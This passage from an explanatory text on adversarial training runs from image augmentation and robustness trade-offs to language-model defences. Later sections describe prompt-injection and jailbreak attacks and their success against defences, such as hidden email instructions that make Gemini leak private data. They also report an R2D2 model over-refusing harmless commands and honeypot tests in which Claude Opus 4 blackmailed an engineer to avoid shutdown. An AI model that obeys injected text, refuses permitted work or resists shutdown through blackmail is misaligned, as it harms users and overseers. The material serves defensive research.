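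With averaging, CutMix raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 3.06 points over random crops, and MixUp by only 0.91. Cutout also beat random crops, but it still showed robust overfitting and gained less from averaging than CutMix did. Liu's experiments with random erasing, which is nearly identical to Cutout, show the same pattern without averaging. Erasing slowed the decline in robustness during training, so the final accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 41.07% to 45.52%, but the best accuracy during training slipped from 47.88% to 47.55%.

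Rebuffi and colleagues suggest that MixUp does worse because blending two images destroys fine detail that a robust network needs, while CutMix keeps that detail within each patch. Consistent with this, MixUp worked best when the blend stayed close to one of the original images, and CutMix worked best with large patches.

The next table compares random crops with CutMix on CIFAR-10 for networks of different sizes, all with weight averaging. The combined attack included parts of AutoAttack and used ε = 8/255.

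| Network | Crops, clean | Crops, attacked | CutMix, clean | CutMix, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.12% | 50.52% | 80.57% | 52.28% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 84.32% | 54.44% | 86.09% | 57.50% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 86.02% | 57.17% | 87.25% | 60.07% |

CutMix improved both clean and robust accuracy in the two wide networks. In the small ResNet-18, it improved robustness but lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points, perhaps because a small network has trouble fitting the harder training images. The benefit was smaller on the SVHN dataset, only about half a point, which the team attributes to photographs that contain several digits, where a pasted patch makes less sense.

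### Generated training images

Augmentation reuses a developer's existing images, but a generative model can produce new ones that resemble them. Gowal and colleagues showed in 2021 that such images improve adversarial training, and in 2023 Wang, Pang and colleagues reached 70.69% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack with higher-quality images. Such training sets contained up to 50 million generated images, compared with 50,000 originals. The generated images serve the same purpose as augmented data, but the program still attacks each one before the network learns from it.

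Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how far this approach could go. They trained networks of many sizes on generated datasets of different sizes and qualities, then fitted a formula to the resulting losses:

L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, while E stays the same. B and E depend on how closely the generated images resemble real ones.

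According to the formula, the 2023 model was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. A network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million, trained with the same amount of computation, scored 71.59%. With more computation, the team reached 73.71% under AutoAttack and 93.68% on clean images. Another of their networks, trained only on generated images, still scored 71.7%.

The 73.71% was a record in 2024, beating the best published score of about 71% on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for image classifiers under attack. Later models may have surpassed it. The score applies to pixel changes of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images in ten classes, and can't be assumed to hold on ImageNet.

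Larger networks alone are unlikely to solve the problem, so progress also needs better methods. The formula predicts that accuracy under attack levels off near 90%. Getting close to that would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest AI chips of 2024. These predictions extrapolate a very long way, since 10³⁰ operations is hundreds of millions of times more than the team's best model used, but the practical conclusion doesn't depend on the exact number.

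### Attacked images that people misread

The limit near 90% may come partly from the test itself. AutoAttack fooled Bartoldson and colleagues' best network on 2,629 test images. When three members of the team tried to classify the attacked versions, they got about 64% right on average, 25 percentage points less than on the same images before the attack.

The team counted an image as valid if at least two of the four people labeled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. 727 of the attacked images were invalid. Most of these no longer showed any clear object, but in 39% of them the attack led most of the people to give the same wrong label as the network.

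Tramèr and colleagues had found a similar problem on MNIST, where the usual limit allows large changes. The new result concerns a limit of 8/255, which researchers generally treat as harmless on CIFAR-10. The network's robustness probably contributes to the problem. An attack on an ordinary network can exploit patterns that people don't see, but a robust network relies less on those patterns, so the attack has to alter features that people use too.

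If people correctly classified every attacked image that the network got right, their average accuracy on the whole test set would be about 90%, close to the limit in the formula. The agreement is suggestive, but the study had only three human participants, all researchers on the project. Removing the invalid images raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%. This correction favours the network, because the team looked for invalid images only among its errors. A fair ranking would need a similar check for every model.

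### Can augmentation do the job alone?

Augmentation takes much less computation than adversarial training, so it would be useful if it could make models as robust without attacking them. Ordinary augmentations fall far short of this. In *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, Yoo and Yoon (2025) trained networks with five advanced augmentations, including AugMix and RandAugment, and attacked them with PGD. On CIFAR-10, when the attack could change each pixel only by a limited amount, the error was 98.48% without these augmentations and between 99.46% and 100% with them. Some of the augmentations helped when the attack was instead limited by the straight-line (L2) distance between the original and altered images. The best, PixMix, reduced that error from 77.67% to 65.24%.

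Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Power of Many*, make a much stronger claim for a two-stage method called the Universal Adversarial Augmenter (UAA). They report robustness comparable to PGD training and far better clean accuracy, without generating adversarial examples for the model during training.

1. Train a generator, a network that takes an image and outputs a perturbation of at most 0.03 per pixel. The generator learns to raise the loss of a classifier whose parameters the program resets to random values at the start of each pass through the data and then keeps fixed.
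2. Freeze the generator and use its perturbations, along with other augmentations, to train the classifier that the developer wants.

The generator therefore learns its perturbations by attacking models other than the one that later trains on them. It doesn't adapt as that model changes, so UAA has the same weakness as a static adversarial set. Unusually, the attacked classifiers are untrained, with random parameters. Resetting those parameters should stop the generator from exploiting the quirks of one network, but it's unclear why perturbations that disturb untrained networks should resemble those that fool a trained one.

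These are the reported accuracies on CIFAR-10, where "erasing" means random erasing.

| Training | Unaltered images | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasing and AugMix | 92.61% | 46.93% | 33.58% |
| UAA alone | 89.37% | 39.93% | 25.06% |
| UAA, erasing and AugMix | 92.29% | 54.62% | 48.83% |
| PGD training | 78.54% | 48.95% | 68.00% |

There are good reasons to doubt these figures. The PGD-trained network did much better under PGD than under FGSM, although PGD is the stronger attack. On CIFAR-100, the UAA network also scored higher under PGD (30.46%) than under FGSM (19.5%). Either the attacks had different limits or the PGD attack was weak. Wang and colleagues attribute the 68.00% to training and testing with the same ten-step attack, but Rice and colleagues did the same with a wide ResNet and got at most 56.8%.

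Soft labels give the correct class a target probability slightly below 1 and spread the rest over the other classes. They raised the accuracy of a RandAugment network under FGSM from 6.37% to 43.48%. Wang and colleagues attribute the increase to a smoother decision boundary, but the labels could also have made the gradient less useful to the attack, and an FGSM test can't distinguish the two explanations. The same doubt applies to the first row of the table, which reports 33.58% under PGD for augmentations that left almost no robustness in Yoo and Yoon's experiments.

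The evaluation also includes the Carlini–Wagner attack, which compares class scores directly and is less easily disturbed by soft labels. UAA kept 46.92% accuracy under this attack, which is some evidence of real robustness. But the paper does not test UAA with AutoAttack or an attack designed for this defence, and it does not state the limit used in its tests. Without those further tests, the result doesn't show that augmentation can replace adversarial training. Even if the result held up, part of the robustness would come from perturbations that an attack had produced.

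### Why clean accuracy can fall

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found that adversarial training improves clean accuracy when training data are scarce, especially on MNIST. This fits the view, which they describe, that adversarial training is the "ultimate" form of data augmentation because it supplies the most difficult variations of every image. As they added training images, the benefit shrank, and with the full datasets adversarial training reduced clean accuracy.

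"Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy" explains the loss of ordinary accuracy with a simple task that has two kinds of feature. The label y is +1 or −1. The first input value equals y with probability 0.95 and −y otherwise. Each of the other d values has a mean of ηy and a standard deviation of 1. In this example, d is 1,600 and η is 0.1.

The faint values are useful non-robust features of the kind Ilyas and colleagues describe. Their average has mean 0.1 in the positive class and standard deviation 1/√1600 = 0.025, so its sign is almost always correct.

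An attacker who may change each value by 0.2 can move that mean to −0.1, but can't change the sign of the first value, which is always +1 or −1.

| Model relies on | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| The faint values | more than 99.99% | less than 0.01% |
| The first value | 95% | 95% |

This conflict applies to every model. After the attack, a positive input with a correct first value looks exactly like an unaltered negative input whose first value is misleading. Such misleading inputs make up 5% of the data. A model with 99% clean accuracy is wrong on at most 1% of all inputs, so it is wrong on at most a fifth of the misleading ones. It gives the same answers to the attacked inputs that look like them, and for those inputs the correct label is the opposite one, so it is right on at most a fifth of them. Inputs with a correct first value make up 95% of the attacked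 data, so the model's accuracy under attack is at most 0.2 × 95% = 19%.

In this task, any model with a clean error of e has an accuracy under attack of at most 19e. Tsipras and colleagues prove that ordinary training gives a standard linear classifier, the support vector machine, more than 99% clean accuracy but less than 1% accuracy under attack. With adversarial training, it reaches 95% on both. Adversarial training works as intended here, and the model loses clean accuracy because it ignores evidence that an attacker can reverse.

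### How much more data does robustness need?

In the two-feature task, the conflict remains even with unlimited data. Robustness can also be harder to learn even when an accurate and robust model exists. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues studied this problem in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), using two bell-shaped classes in d dimensions.

Suppose the data has d = 10,000 dimensions. The positive class has a mean of +1 or −1 in each dimension, and the learner doesn't know which. The negative class has the opposite means, and each value has noise with a standard deviation of 5. The learner reverses the signs of the negative training examples, averages them with the positive ones, and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier.

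With one training example, the classifier's ordinary accuracy is above 99.9%, because the noise in its 10,000 weights mostly cancels when it adds up the evidence. But an attacker who can change each input value by 0.25 can exploit the noise in every weight at once, which reduces accuracy to about 50%. With four training examples, the noise is half as large, and accuracy under the same attack is above 99.9%.

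Schmidt and colleagues prove that, for a fixed ε and a noise level at which one example is enough for ordinary accuracy, the number of examples needed for robust learning grows roughly as ε²√d, where d is the dimension of the data. Up to a logarithmic factor, this holds for every learning algorithm and every kind of model, so a better algorithm couldn't avoid the need for more data.

CIFAR-10 networks behave as the theory would suggest, even though real images don't follow a bell-shaped distribution. One of the team's networks correctly classified almost all the attacked training images but only 47% of the attacked test images. Its accuracy on clean test images was about 87%. On SVHN, as the team added training data, clean accuracy stopped improving well before robust accuracy did.

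The structure of the data also matters. In a second artificial task, every value is +1 or −1, and a classifier that first rounds each input value to the nearer of the two can be robust after seeing one example. Most MNIST pixels are close to black or white, so rounding helps there too, which may be why robustness is much easier to achieve on MNIST than on colour photographs.

### Is the trade-off unavoidable?

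Tsipras and colleagues proved that accuracy and robustness can unavoidably conflict, but only for a task they constructed. Many researchers instead attribute the accuracy lost in practice to limited data, as Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues argued in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020).

A small example shows how correct extra data can make a model worse. Each input has three values, and the correct answer is the first minus the second; the third is irrelevant. The learner picks the weights with the smallest sum of squares that fit the training data. From the single example (1, 0, 0), with answer 1, it learns the weights (1, 0, 0).

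Suppose we now add a perturbed copy, (2, 1, 1), whose correct answer is also 1. The smallest weights that fit both examples are (1, −0.5, −0.5). The second weight has moved towards its correct value of −1, but the third has moved away from 0. If the second value has a variance of 1 in use and the third a variance of 9, the average squared error rises from 1 to 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 9 = 2.5. Clean error rose even though a perfect rule existed and every label was right. Adding a third example, (1, 0, 1) with answer 1, reduces the error to 0, because only the correct weights (1, −1, 0) fit all three.

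The results on CIFAR-10 support this explanation to some extent. Mądry and colleagues' network had 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% under their strongest attack. Bartoldson and colleagues' network, trained with millions of generated images, had 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% under attack. It was also larger and used a better training method, so the extra data doesn't explain all of the improvement. But if the trade-off were mostly inherent in the task, it would be hard to improve both figures so much at once. Ordinary networks are still more accurate on clean images, and the best reach nearly 100%.

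The choice of perturbation set can also create a conflict between robustness and clean accuracy. In the two-feature task, reducing ε from 0.2 to 0.05 leaves the average of the faint values with a mean of 0.05 under attack, two standard deviations above zero. A model that uses only this average then has 97.7% accuracy under attack and more than 99.99% on clean inputs, both higher than a model that relies on the first value. Whether the larger limit is reasonable depends on whether people would want the model to ignore the faint values. On photographs, some permitted changes make an image invalid, and training a model to ignore those changes trains it to ignore real evidence of the class. Perturbations that suit the task need not reduce clean accuracy. On ImageNet, worst-of-10 training on rotations left it essentially unchanged.

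### Adversarial examples that raise clean accuracy

Training on adversarial examples can even improve clean accuracy on a large dataset. *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2019) proposed AdvProp, which minimises the sum of the losses on the clean image and its attacked version. Goodfellow and colleagues had used almost the same objective, but it usually reduces clean accuracy on ImageNet. Xie and colleagues suspected that batch normalisation was the cause.

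Batch normalisation rescales each internal value using its mean and variance over a batch of images. Suppose a value has a mean of 0 on clean images and 2 on attacked ones, with a variance of 1 in each group. If a batch contains equal numbers of both, the mean is 1 and the variance is 2, which are wrong for both groups. AdvProp therefore keeps separate normalisation statistics for clean and attacked images but uses the same other layers for both. It also uses the attacked-image statistics when computing the attacks. After training, it discards them and uses only the clean-image statistics.

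Xie and colleagues tested this on EfficientNets, a family of image classifiers numbered upwards from B0, the smallest. The table gives accuracy on clean ImageNet images.

| Training | EfficientNet-B3 | EfficientNet-B7 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 81.7% | 84.5% |
| Attacked images only | 78.2% | not given |
| Attacked images, then clean ones | 81.5% | 84.8% |
| AdvProp | not given | 85.2% |

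The gain on B7 is about 350 more correct answers on the 50,000 validation images. Both networks already used a strong random augmentation policy, so the adversarial examples added something that those random changes didn't. Networks smaller than B4 gained at most 0.4 points, and larger ones at least 0.6. This fits the team's view that adversarial examples prevent large networks from overfitting. If they only made up for a lack of capacity, one would expect the smaller networks to gain more.

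The improvement was greater on unusual images. B7's accuracy rose by 7.0 points to 44.7% on ImageNet-A, the photographs selected because ResNet-50 misclassified them, and by 4.8 points on images with altered textures. A larger network, B8, reached 85.5% on ordinary ImageNet, beating the best result published at the time from a network with over nine times as many parameters and 3.5 billion additional training images.

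AdvProp is consistent with the proof by Tsipras and colleagues, whose bound concerns a single classifier that has to be accurate on both clean and attacked inputs. AdvProp's separate statistics let the network process the two kinds of image differently during training, and only the version for clean images is used after training. The attacks are also weak, with changes of at most 4/255, and the aim is clean accuracy. Xie and colleagues call AdvProp a type of data augmentation. Like adversarial training, it generates inputs by attacking the current model, but its purpose is that of augmentation.

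AdvProp's main drawback is the amount of computation needed to produce the attacks. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) reports that simply shortening AdvProp's training to 15 passes through the data severely reduced its accuracy, and instead tries to keep the benefits with adversarial examples that take less computation. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) reports that similar uses of adversarial examples have also improved performance on unaltered data in learning from partly labelled images, answering questions about pictures and matching pictures with text.

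## Does the distinction hold for language models?

The distinction partly holds for language models. Developers can still choose whether to use the current model to select training inputs, and this choice affects robustness about as much as it does for images. But Goodfellow and colleagues described adversarial inputs as unlikely to occur naturally, which no longer fits because people regularly send hostile text to language models.

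### What changes when the input is text

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An attacker can't change a token by 0.007, as they can a pixel value, so they have to replace tokens, add some or rewrite the whole prompt. A small step along the gradient usually ends at a point between tokens that doesn't correspond to any text. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ ways to add 20 tokens to a request.

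Text also has no small distance ε within which every edit preserves the meaning. Adding the single token "not" reverses a sentence's meaning, while two requests with almost no words in common can mean the same thing. Researchers therefore usually define the perturbation set by what the attacker controls, such as the end of a prompt or the body of an email.

A wrong answer is now a harmful or manipulated response. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, a report from Google DeepMind, distinguish two main kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user words a request so as to get past the model's safety training. A harmful request is still harmful after rewording, so refusing remains the correct answer. In an indirect prompt injection, the user is honest, but someone else has hidden instructions in a web page or email that the model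 reads while doing the user's task. The correct response is then whatever the model should have done without the hidden instructions. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, write this as a condition on an ideal model:

ideal model's response to the injected input = undefended model's response to the clean input

This corresponds to keeping the label on an altered image. It assumes that the model can distinguish trusted from untrusted text. Chen and colleagues exclude cases where the model has to infer which is which, or where the user wants it to follow instructions in the data.

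Researchers measure these attacks by their success rate, so a lower rate is better for the defender. The rate depends heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, there is a 99.97% chance that at least one of 800 attempts will succeed.

Prompt injections already occur outside the laboratory. Chen and colleagues describe an attacker who posted an issue with a carefully written title on the code-sharing site GitHub. A coding agent, a language model that can run programs, read the title and executed the attacker's code. We should therefore expect such agents to receive hostile inputs, and a random sample of their traffic might contain some. But people would have written those attacks for earlier models, and an attacker can study the latest model and write new ones.

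### Fine-tuning on a fixed collection

The simplest defence is to collect hostile prompts, pair them with good responses and fine-tune the model on them. Meta-SecAlign, a 2025 defence against prompt injection, generates its prompts automatically. It takes an instruction with accompanying data and uses a fixed template to insert a second instruction, chosen at random from the same dataset, at the start or end of that data. It then trains the model to prefer the response to the first instruction over the response to the second.

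This procedure doesn't search for the model's current weaknesses, so in that respect it is data augmentation, even though the inputs imitate an attacker's. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) applies the same label to methods that generate attacks with a program and then fine-tune on the stored results, because such training doesn't adapt to the worst case as the model changes.

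*PIPETTE* (2026) describes a common practice in industry and research of running an automated search once for injections that succeed against the initial model, then training on the results. These examples should be more difficult than ones from a random template, but they still reflect the weaknesses the model had before training.

### Training Gemini against hidden instructions

Google DeepMind used this kind of training to develop Gemini 2.5. In the tests, a user asks Gemini to summarise an email or calendar entry that contains instructions to send the user's private information to an attacker. Shi and colleagues built the training data in three stages.

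1. They created varied conversations in which Gemini uses tools, such as email or a calendar, and has access to invented private information.
2. They used automated attacks to generate thousands of hidden instructions that made the model leak that information, and inserted them into the conversations.
3. They generated safe responses by adding a warning to the prompt, and kept those that did what the user had asked and ignored the attacker.

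They then fine-tuned the model on the safe responses and used reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good responses it generates itself. Training and testing used different tools, conversations and private details, but the same attack algorithms. For example, the training data included email but not the calendar.

The first test reused hidden instructions that the team had optimised against Gemini 2.0. On 1,799 prompts involving five held-out tools, these instructions succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. The team then ran the attacks from scratch against Gemini 2.5. The table shows the share of test conversations in which the best hidden instruction made the model leak a passport number.

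| Attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

TAP and Actor Critic write instructions in ordinary language, while Beam Search produces strings of random-looking tokens. After training, Beam Search almost never succeeded, but TAP still worked nearly every time on the calendar. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness if they had stopped after the first test.

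They report an average reduction of about 47%, which the table shows is in percentage points. The average reduction was almost the same for the held-out calendar tool as for email, so the protection carries over to new tools. As Shi and colleagues acknowledge, it is unknown whether it also carries over to new attack algorithms. The comparison is also between two generations of Gemini, which differ in much more than this training. The team had found that models better at following instructions are sometimes easier to attack, so the effect of the training alone could be larger than the table suggests.

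In one case, a prompt warning the model not to reveal private information was more effective than the training. It cut TAP's success rate on the calendar to 10.8% for Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% for Gemini 2.5. But users sometimes want an assistant to share private details with someone they trust, and the team suspects that the warning works unusually well in their simple test scenario.

Shi and colleagues saw no noticeable loss of general ability and argue that adversarial training need not make a model worse. The adversarially trained Gemini 2.5 Flash matched other leading models on a public leaderboard based on users' preferences. That result makes a large loss unlikely, but we can't tell from it how the same model would have scored without the training.

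### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The papers introducing these defences had mostly used fixed collections of known attacks, or general-purpose attacks with little computation, and most reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues instead chose and tuned an attack for each defence, and the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

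| Defence | Approach | Success rate of the tailored attack |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | above 95% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 96% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model a second time with a different request and compares its actions | 95% |

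Tailored attacks often succeeded far more often than a benchmark's fixed attacks. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks with hidden instructions, Meta-SecAlign had reported a 2% success rate for the fixed attacks, but the tailored attack succeeded 96% of the time. Against Prompt Sandwiching, the success rate rose from as little as 1% to above 95%. The result for MELON depended on what the attacker knew, and an attacker with no knowledge of the defence succeeded 76% of the time. The percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because each was measured with the benchmark and scoring from that defence's original paper.

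Athalye and colleagues had broken most of the image defences they examined in 2018 in much the same way. But simple programs find adversarial examples for images far better than people do, whereas people still have the advantage in attacking language models. Nasr and colleagues held a competition in which more than 500 participants together found successful attacks in every scenario the team compared, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of them. The comparison favours the participants, since it pools hundreds of people against one program, but it still means that surviving an automated attack is weaker evidence of robustness for a language model than surviving PGD is for an image classifier.

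Nasr and colleagues conclude that training on fixed or weak attacks doesn't generalise, and that meaningful robustness requires optimising the attacks inside the training loop. Their experiments support the first claim, but they rely on research with images for the second, because none of the three trained defences they attacked regenerates its examples throughout training.

### Regenerating prompts against the current model

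*HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark of harmful requests, introduced Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), a method that regenerates adversarial prompts during training. It uses GCG, an attack that searches for extra tokens that make a harmful answer more likely.

1. Start a pool of 180 harmful requests, each with a target, which is the text of a harmful answer that the attack tries to produce.
2. Draw eight requests from the pool and improve their attacks with five steps of GCG against the current model.
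3. Compute the loss on the attacked requests and on ordinary conversations, and update the model.
4. Return the improved attacks to the pool and repeat, resetting 20% of the pool every 50 updates to keep it varied.

The loss on each attacked request has two parts:

−ln(1 − probability of the target) − ln(probability of a refusal)

The first part of the loss pushes the model away from the harmful answer. Its value is 2.3 if the attack has raised that answer's probability to 0.9, and 0.01 if the probability is only 0.01. The second part pushes the model towards a fixed refusal. The loss on ordinary conversations is there to stop the model from satisfying both parts by refusing everything.

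The pool saves a lot of computing time. Building one GCG attack from scratch takes about 20 minutes on one A100 chip, so building eight new attacks for each of 500 updates would take over 1,300 chip-hours. R2D2 needed 128 chip-hours in total. The pool resembles the one that Szegedy and colleagues used in 2013.

GCG succeeded against the R2D2 model 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the most robust open models of the time. The R2D2 model also resisted every other attack in the benchmark better than Zephyr, a similar model without this training. But the improvement was smaller for attacks unlike GCG, including PAIR and TAP, which use a second language model to rewrite the request. *HarmBench* suggests that training may need to include several different attacks.

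Xhonneux and colleagues later found that the R2D2 model had partly learned to refuse commands, harmful or not, because most of the harmful requests in its training data were phrased that way. It refused "Tell me a story" but complied with a politely worded version, and the same change of wording also got it to comply with harmful requests. Standard knowledge tests had missed the excessive refusals because they usually leave out the formatting that marks a conversation, and the model behaved differently without it. A fair test of usefulness has to use the same formatting as the safety test, since users can't switch it on and off.

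### Perturbing the model's internal representations

Searching through text is slow, but a language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. A program can alter these numbers by small amounts and follow the gradient as it would with pixels. Xhonneux and colleagues call this continuous adversarial training (CAT). For each harmful request x with a harmful answer ŷ, the program repeats this step ten times:

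δ ← δ + α · sign(∇ log f(ŷ | x + δ))

Here f(ŷ | x + δ) is the probability that the model gives the harmful answer when the program adds δ to the embeddings, and α is the step size. The total change to each token's embedding may not exceed ε, which the team set at 5% to 10% of the average size of an embedding. The program then updates the model to make the harmful answer less likely and a refusal more likely. It also trains the model on ordinary conversations.

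The attack is essentially PGD, except that it aims for one particular answer instead of any error.

The altered embeddings generally don't correspond to any tokens, so nobody could type the inputs the model trains on. They are even less realistic than the altered panda, which can be saved as an image file. Real attacks also fall outside the perturbation set, because they add words or rewrite the request, while CAT slightly shifts the embeddings of existing tokens. Resistance to the training perturbations therefore doesn't guarantee resistance to any attack in text, and experiments are needed to determine whether it helps.

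Xhonneux and colleagues tested this with three text attacks, so both the attack method and the type of perturbation differed from those CAT used in training. In a test of only 40 requests, PAIR succeeded on 4 (10%) against the Zephyr model trained with CAT and on 16 (40%) against R2D2. PAIR still had a high success rate against Phi-3-Mini and Mistral-7B after CAT. A variant called CAPO, which uses preference training, reduced the success of all the attacks on Phi-3-Mini to zero. Fine-tuning Gemma in the same way but without the perturbations did not improve its robustness, so the benefit came from the attacks and not just from training on harmful requests with refusals.

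They estimate that CAT needs at least 299 times less computation than R2D2. Their count assumes 2,000 updates for R2D2, while *HarmBench* reports 500. The 128 chip-hours from *HarmBench* and CAT's 3.2 seconds per update give a factor closer to 180, which is still large enough to make the method practical for many more researchers.

Latent adversarial training (LAT) applies the same idea deeper in the network. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) gives its objective as minimising

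average over (x, y, ŷ) of [ maximum over δ of L(y) − L(ŷ) ]

where y is a harmless answer, ŷ a harmful one, and the program adds δ to the model's internal values. The attack makes the harmless answer less likely and the harmful one more likely, and training reverses this. If an attack raises L(y) from 1 to 4 and lowers L(ŷ) from 6 to 2, the difference rises from −5 to 2, and the update brings it back down. That implementation perturbs the embeddings and three later layers with 16 steps of PGD. As *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) explains, the main attraction is that the program never has to search for tokens.

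Researchers are still working out why robustness in embedding space carries over to text. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation and tests a modified form of CAT on six jailbreak attacks, four that add tokens to the request and two that rewrite it. Another approach, MixAT, adds some text attacks to continuous training and takes about as long to run as CAT, according to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026).

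Data augmentation has the same problem. MixUp can't blend two texts directly, because there is no token halfway between "cat" and "invoice". *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that text versions of MixUp blend embeddings or hidden values instead.

### Regenerating prompt injections in 2026

*SecPO* provides the best evidence so far for Nasr and colleagues' claim about attacks inside the training loop. Chen and colleagues, some of whom had also built Meta-SecAlign, started from the same kind of randomly inserted instructions. For each training example, they ran 30 rounds in which a second language model proposed eight rewordings, the model in training responded to each, and a third model scored how far each response followed the injected instruction. The model was then trained on the most successful of the 240 attempts, and rewordings for the next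 batch were tested on the updated model. The 19,157 examples required 4.6 million attempts in total, and training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model took 18 hours on 16 H200 chips.

*SecPO* also changes the loss. Meta-SecAlign's preference training compares the model with a frozen copy of the original to keep it from drifting too far. But the frozen copy also receives the injected input and often follows the injected instruction, so the model already counts as improved if it does so less often than the copy. *SecPO* gives the frozen copy the clean input instead. Suppose the model in training gives the good and the hijacked response a probability of 0.4 each. The copy gives them 0.1 and 0.8 on the injected input, and 0.8 and 0.0001 on the clean input. With the paper's settings, the update is then about 1.6 times as large under the new loss. Xhonneux and colleagues had also given the frozen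 copy unperturbed inputs in CAPO, because training was unstable otherwise.

Training used PAIR to search for attacks. The tests used three other methods, Genetic, TAP and PISmith, adapted to each model and run on new inputs. A Genetic or TAP attack counts as successful if any of up to 800 attempts works, and a PISmith attack if any of ten does.

| Attack on the Llama model | Undefended | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO with regenerated attacks |
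|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates | 98.1% | 1.8% | 1.4% |
| Genetic | 100.0% | 89.1% | 12.3% |
| TAP | 100.0% | 84.6% | 12.2% |
| PISmith | 98.7% | 95.1% | 7.0% |

On the fixed templates, the two defences are less than half a percentage point apart, so a static test would have made them look equally good. The adaptive attacks, however, succeed on average 89.6% of the time against one and 10.5% against the other.

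Regeneration accounts for only part of this difference. Chen and colleagues estimate that it lowered success rates by a factor of 1.5 to 14.5, depending on the attack, and that the new loss lowered them by a further factor of 2.4 to 4.6. Where regeneration helped least, more than half of the attacks would still have succeeded without the new loss.

A second experiment complicates the case for regeneration, because it suggests that a fixed collection can work well if its examples are strong enough. The team saved the injections from the Llama run and used them as a static adversarial set to fine-tune Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model from a different developer. The same three attacks, run afresh against Qwen, had an average success rate of 9.2%, compared with 92.6% for Meta-SecAlign. The saved injections came from a long search against a model that was itself improving, which may have made them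 more varied than attacks on a frozen model. Injections in ordinary language may also transfer better than pixel patterns, because they depend more on what the text means and less on the quirks of one network. The new loss helped here too, so the result isn't due to the collection alone.

Neither model lost general ability. Across six benchmarks, the Llama model's average rose from 46.9% to 47.5% after training, and Qwen's rose from 88.9% to 89.1%. One likely reason is that the input format labels text as trusted or untrusted, and Chen and colleagues assume that an attacker can't change these labels. Relying on a label that is always right doesn't reduce accuracy, unlike relying on the robust but imperfect feature in Tsipras and colleagues' task. Real agents may not always receive such reliable labels.

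Qwen's protection carried over to tasks with tools, although its training contained none. On 80 AgentDojo tasks, the Genetic attack succeeded 8.8% of the time against Qwen and 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign. On DTaP-Bench, a larger set of fixed but strong injections, the success rate against Qwen was 7.6%. Chen and colleagues measured 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and cite 8.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, but each model ran inside different software, so the comparison is rough. It also uses fixed attacks, and Meta-SecAlign's record shows how misleading a good score on those can be.

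The developers ran all of *SecPO*'s adaptive tests themselves. Nasr and colleagues and Athalye and colleagues broke most of the defences they examined, so it would be sensible to wait for outsiders, including human attackers, to test *SecPO* before relying on the 10% figure.

### Why developers keep some safety tests out of training

Developers also test whether a model behaves badly when no attacker has reworded its input. Anthropic's tests of "agentic misalignment" give a model a goal and a chance to pursue it unethically, for example by blackmailing an engineer who plans to shut it down. Such a scenario is a honeypot, an opportunity to misbehave, created only to see whether the model takes it. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that the company's Claude Opus 4 model used blackmail up to 96% of the time.

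*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the longer account of the same research, reports a test of the obvious remedy, which is to train on similar scenarios. The researchers generated honeypots that resembled the test and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model had behaved well. The average rate of misbehaviour across three honeypot tests fell only from 22% to 15%.

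They then produced new responses in which the model also discussed its values and ethical reasons, and training on the best of these reduced the rate to about 3%. Almost tripling the data, to 85 million tokens, reduced it to about 1%. But training directly on test-like prompts improved the models mainly on the test that the training data imitated. It didn't improve their results on a separate automated assessment of many other kinds of misbehaviour.

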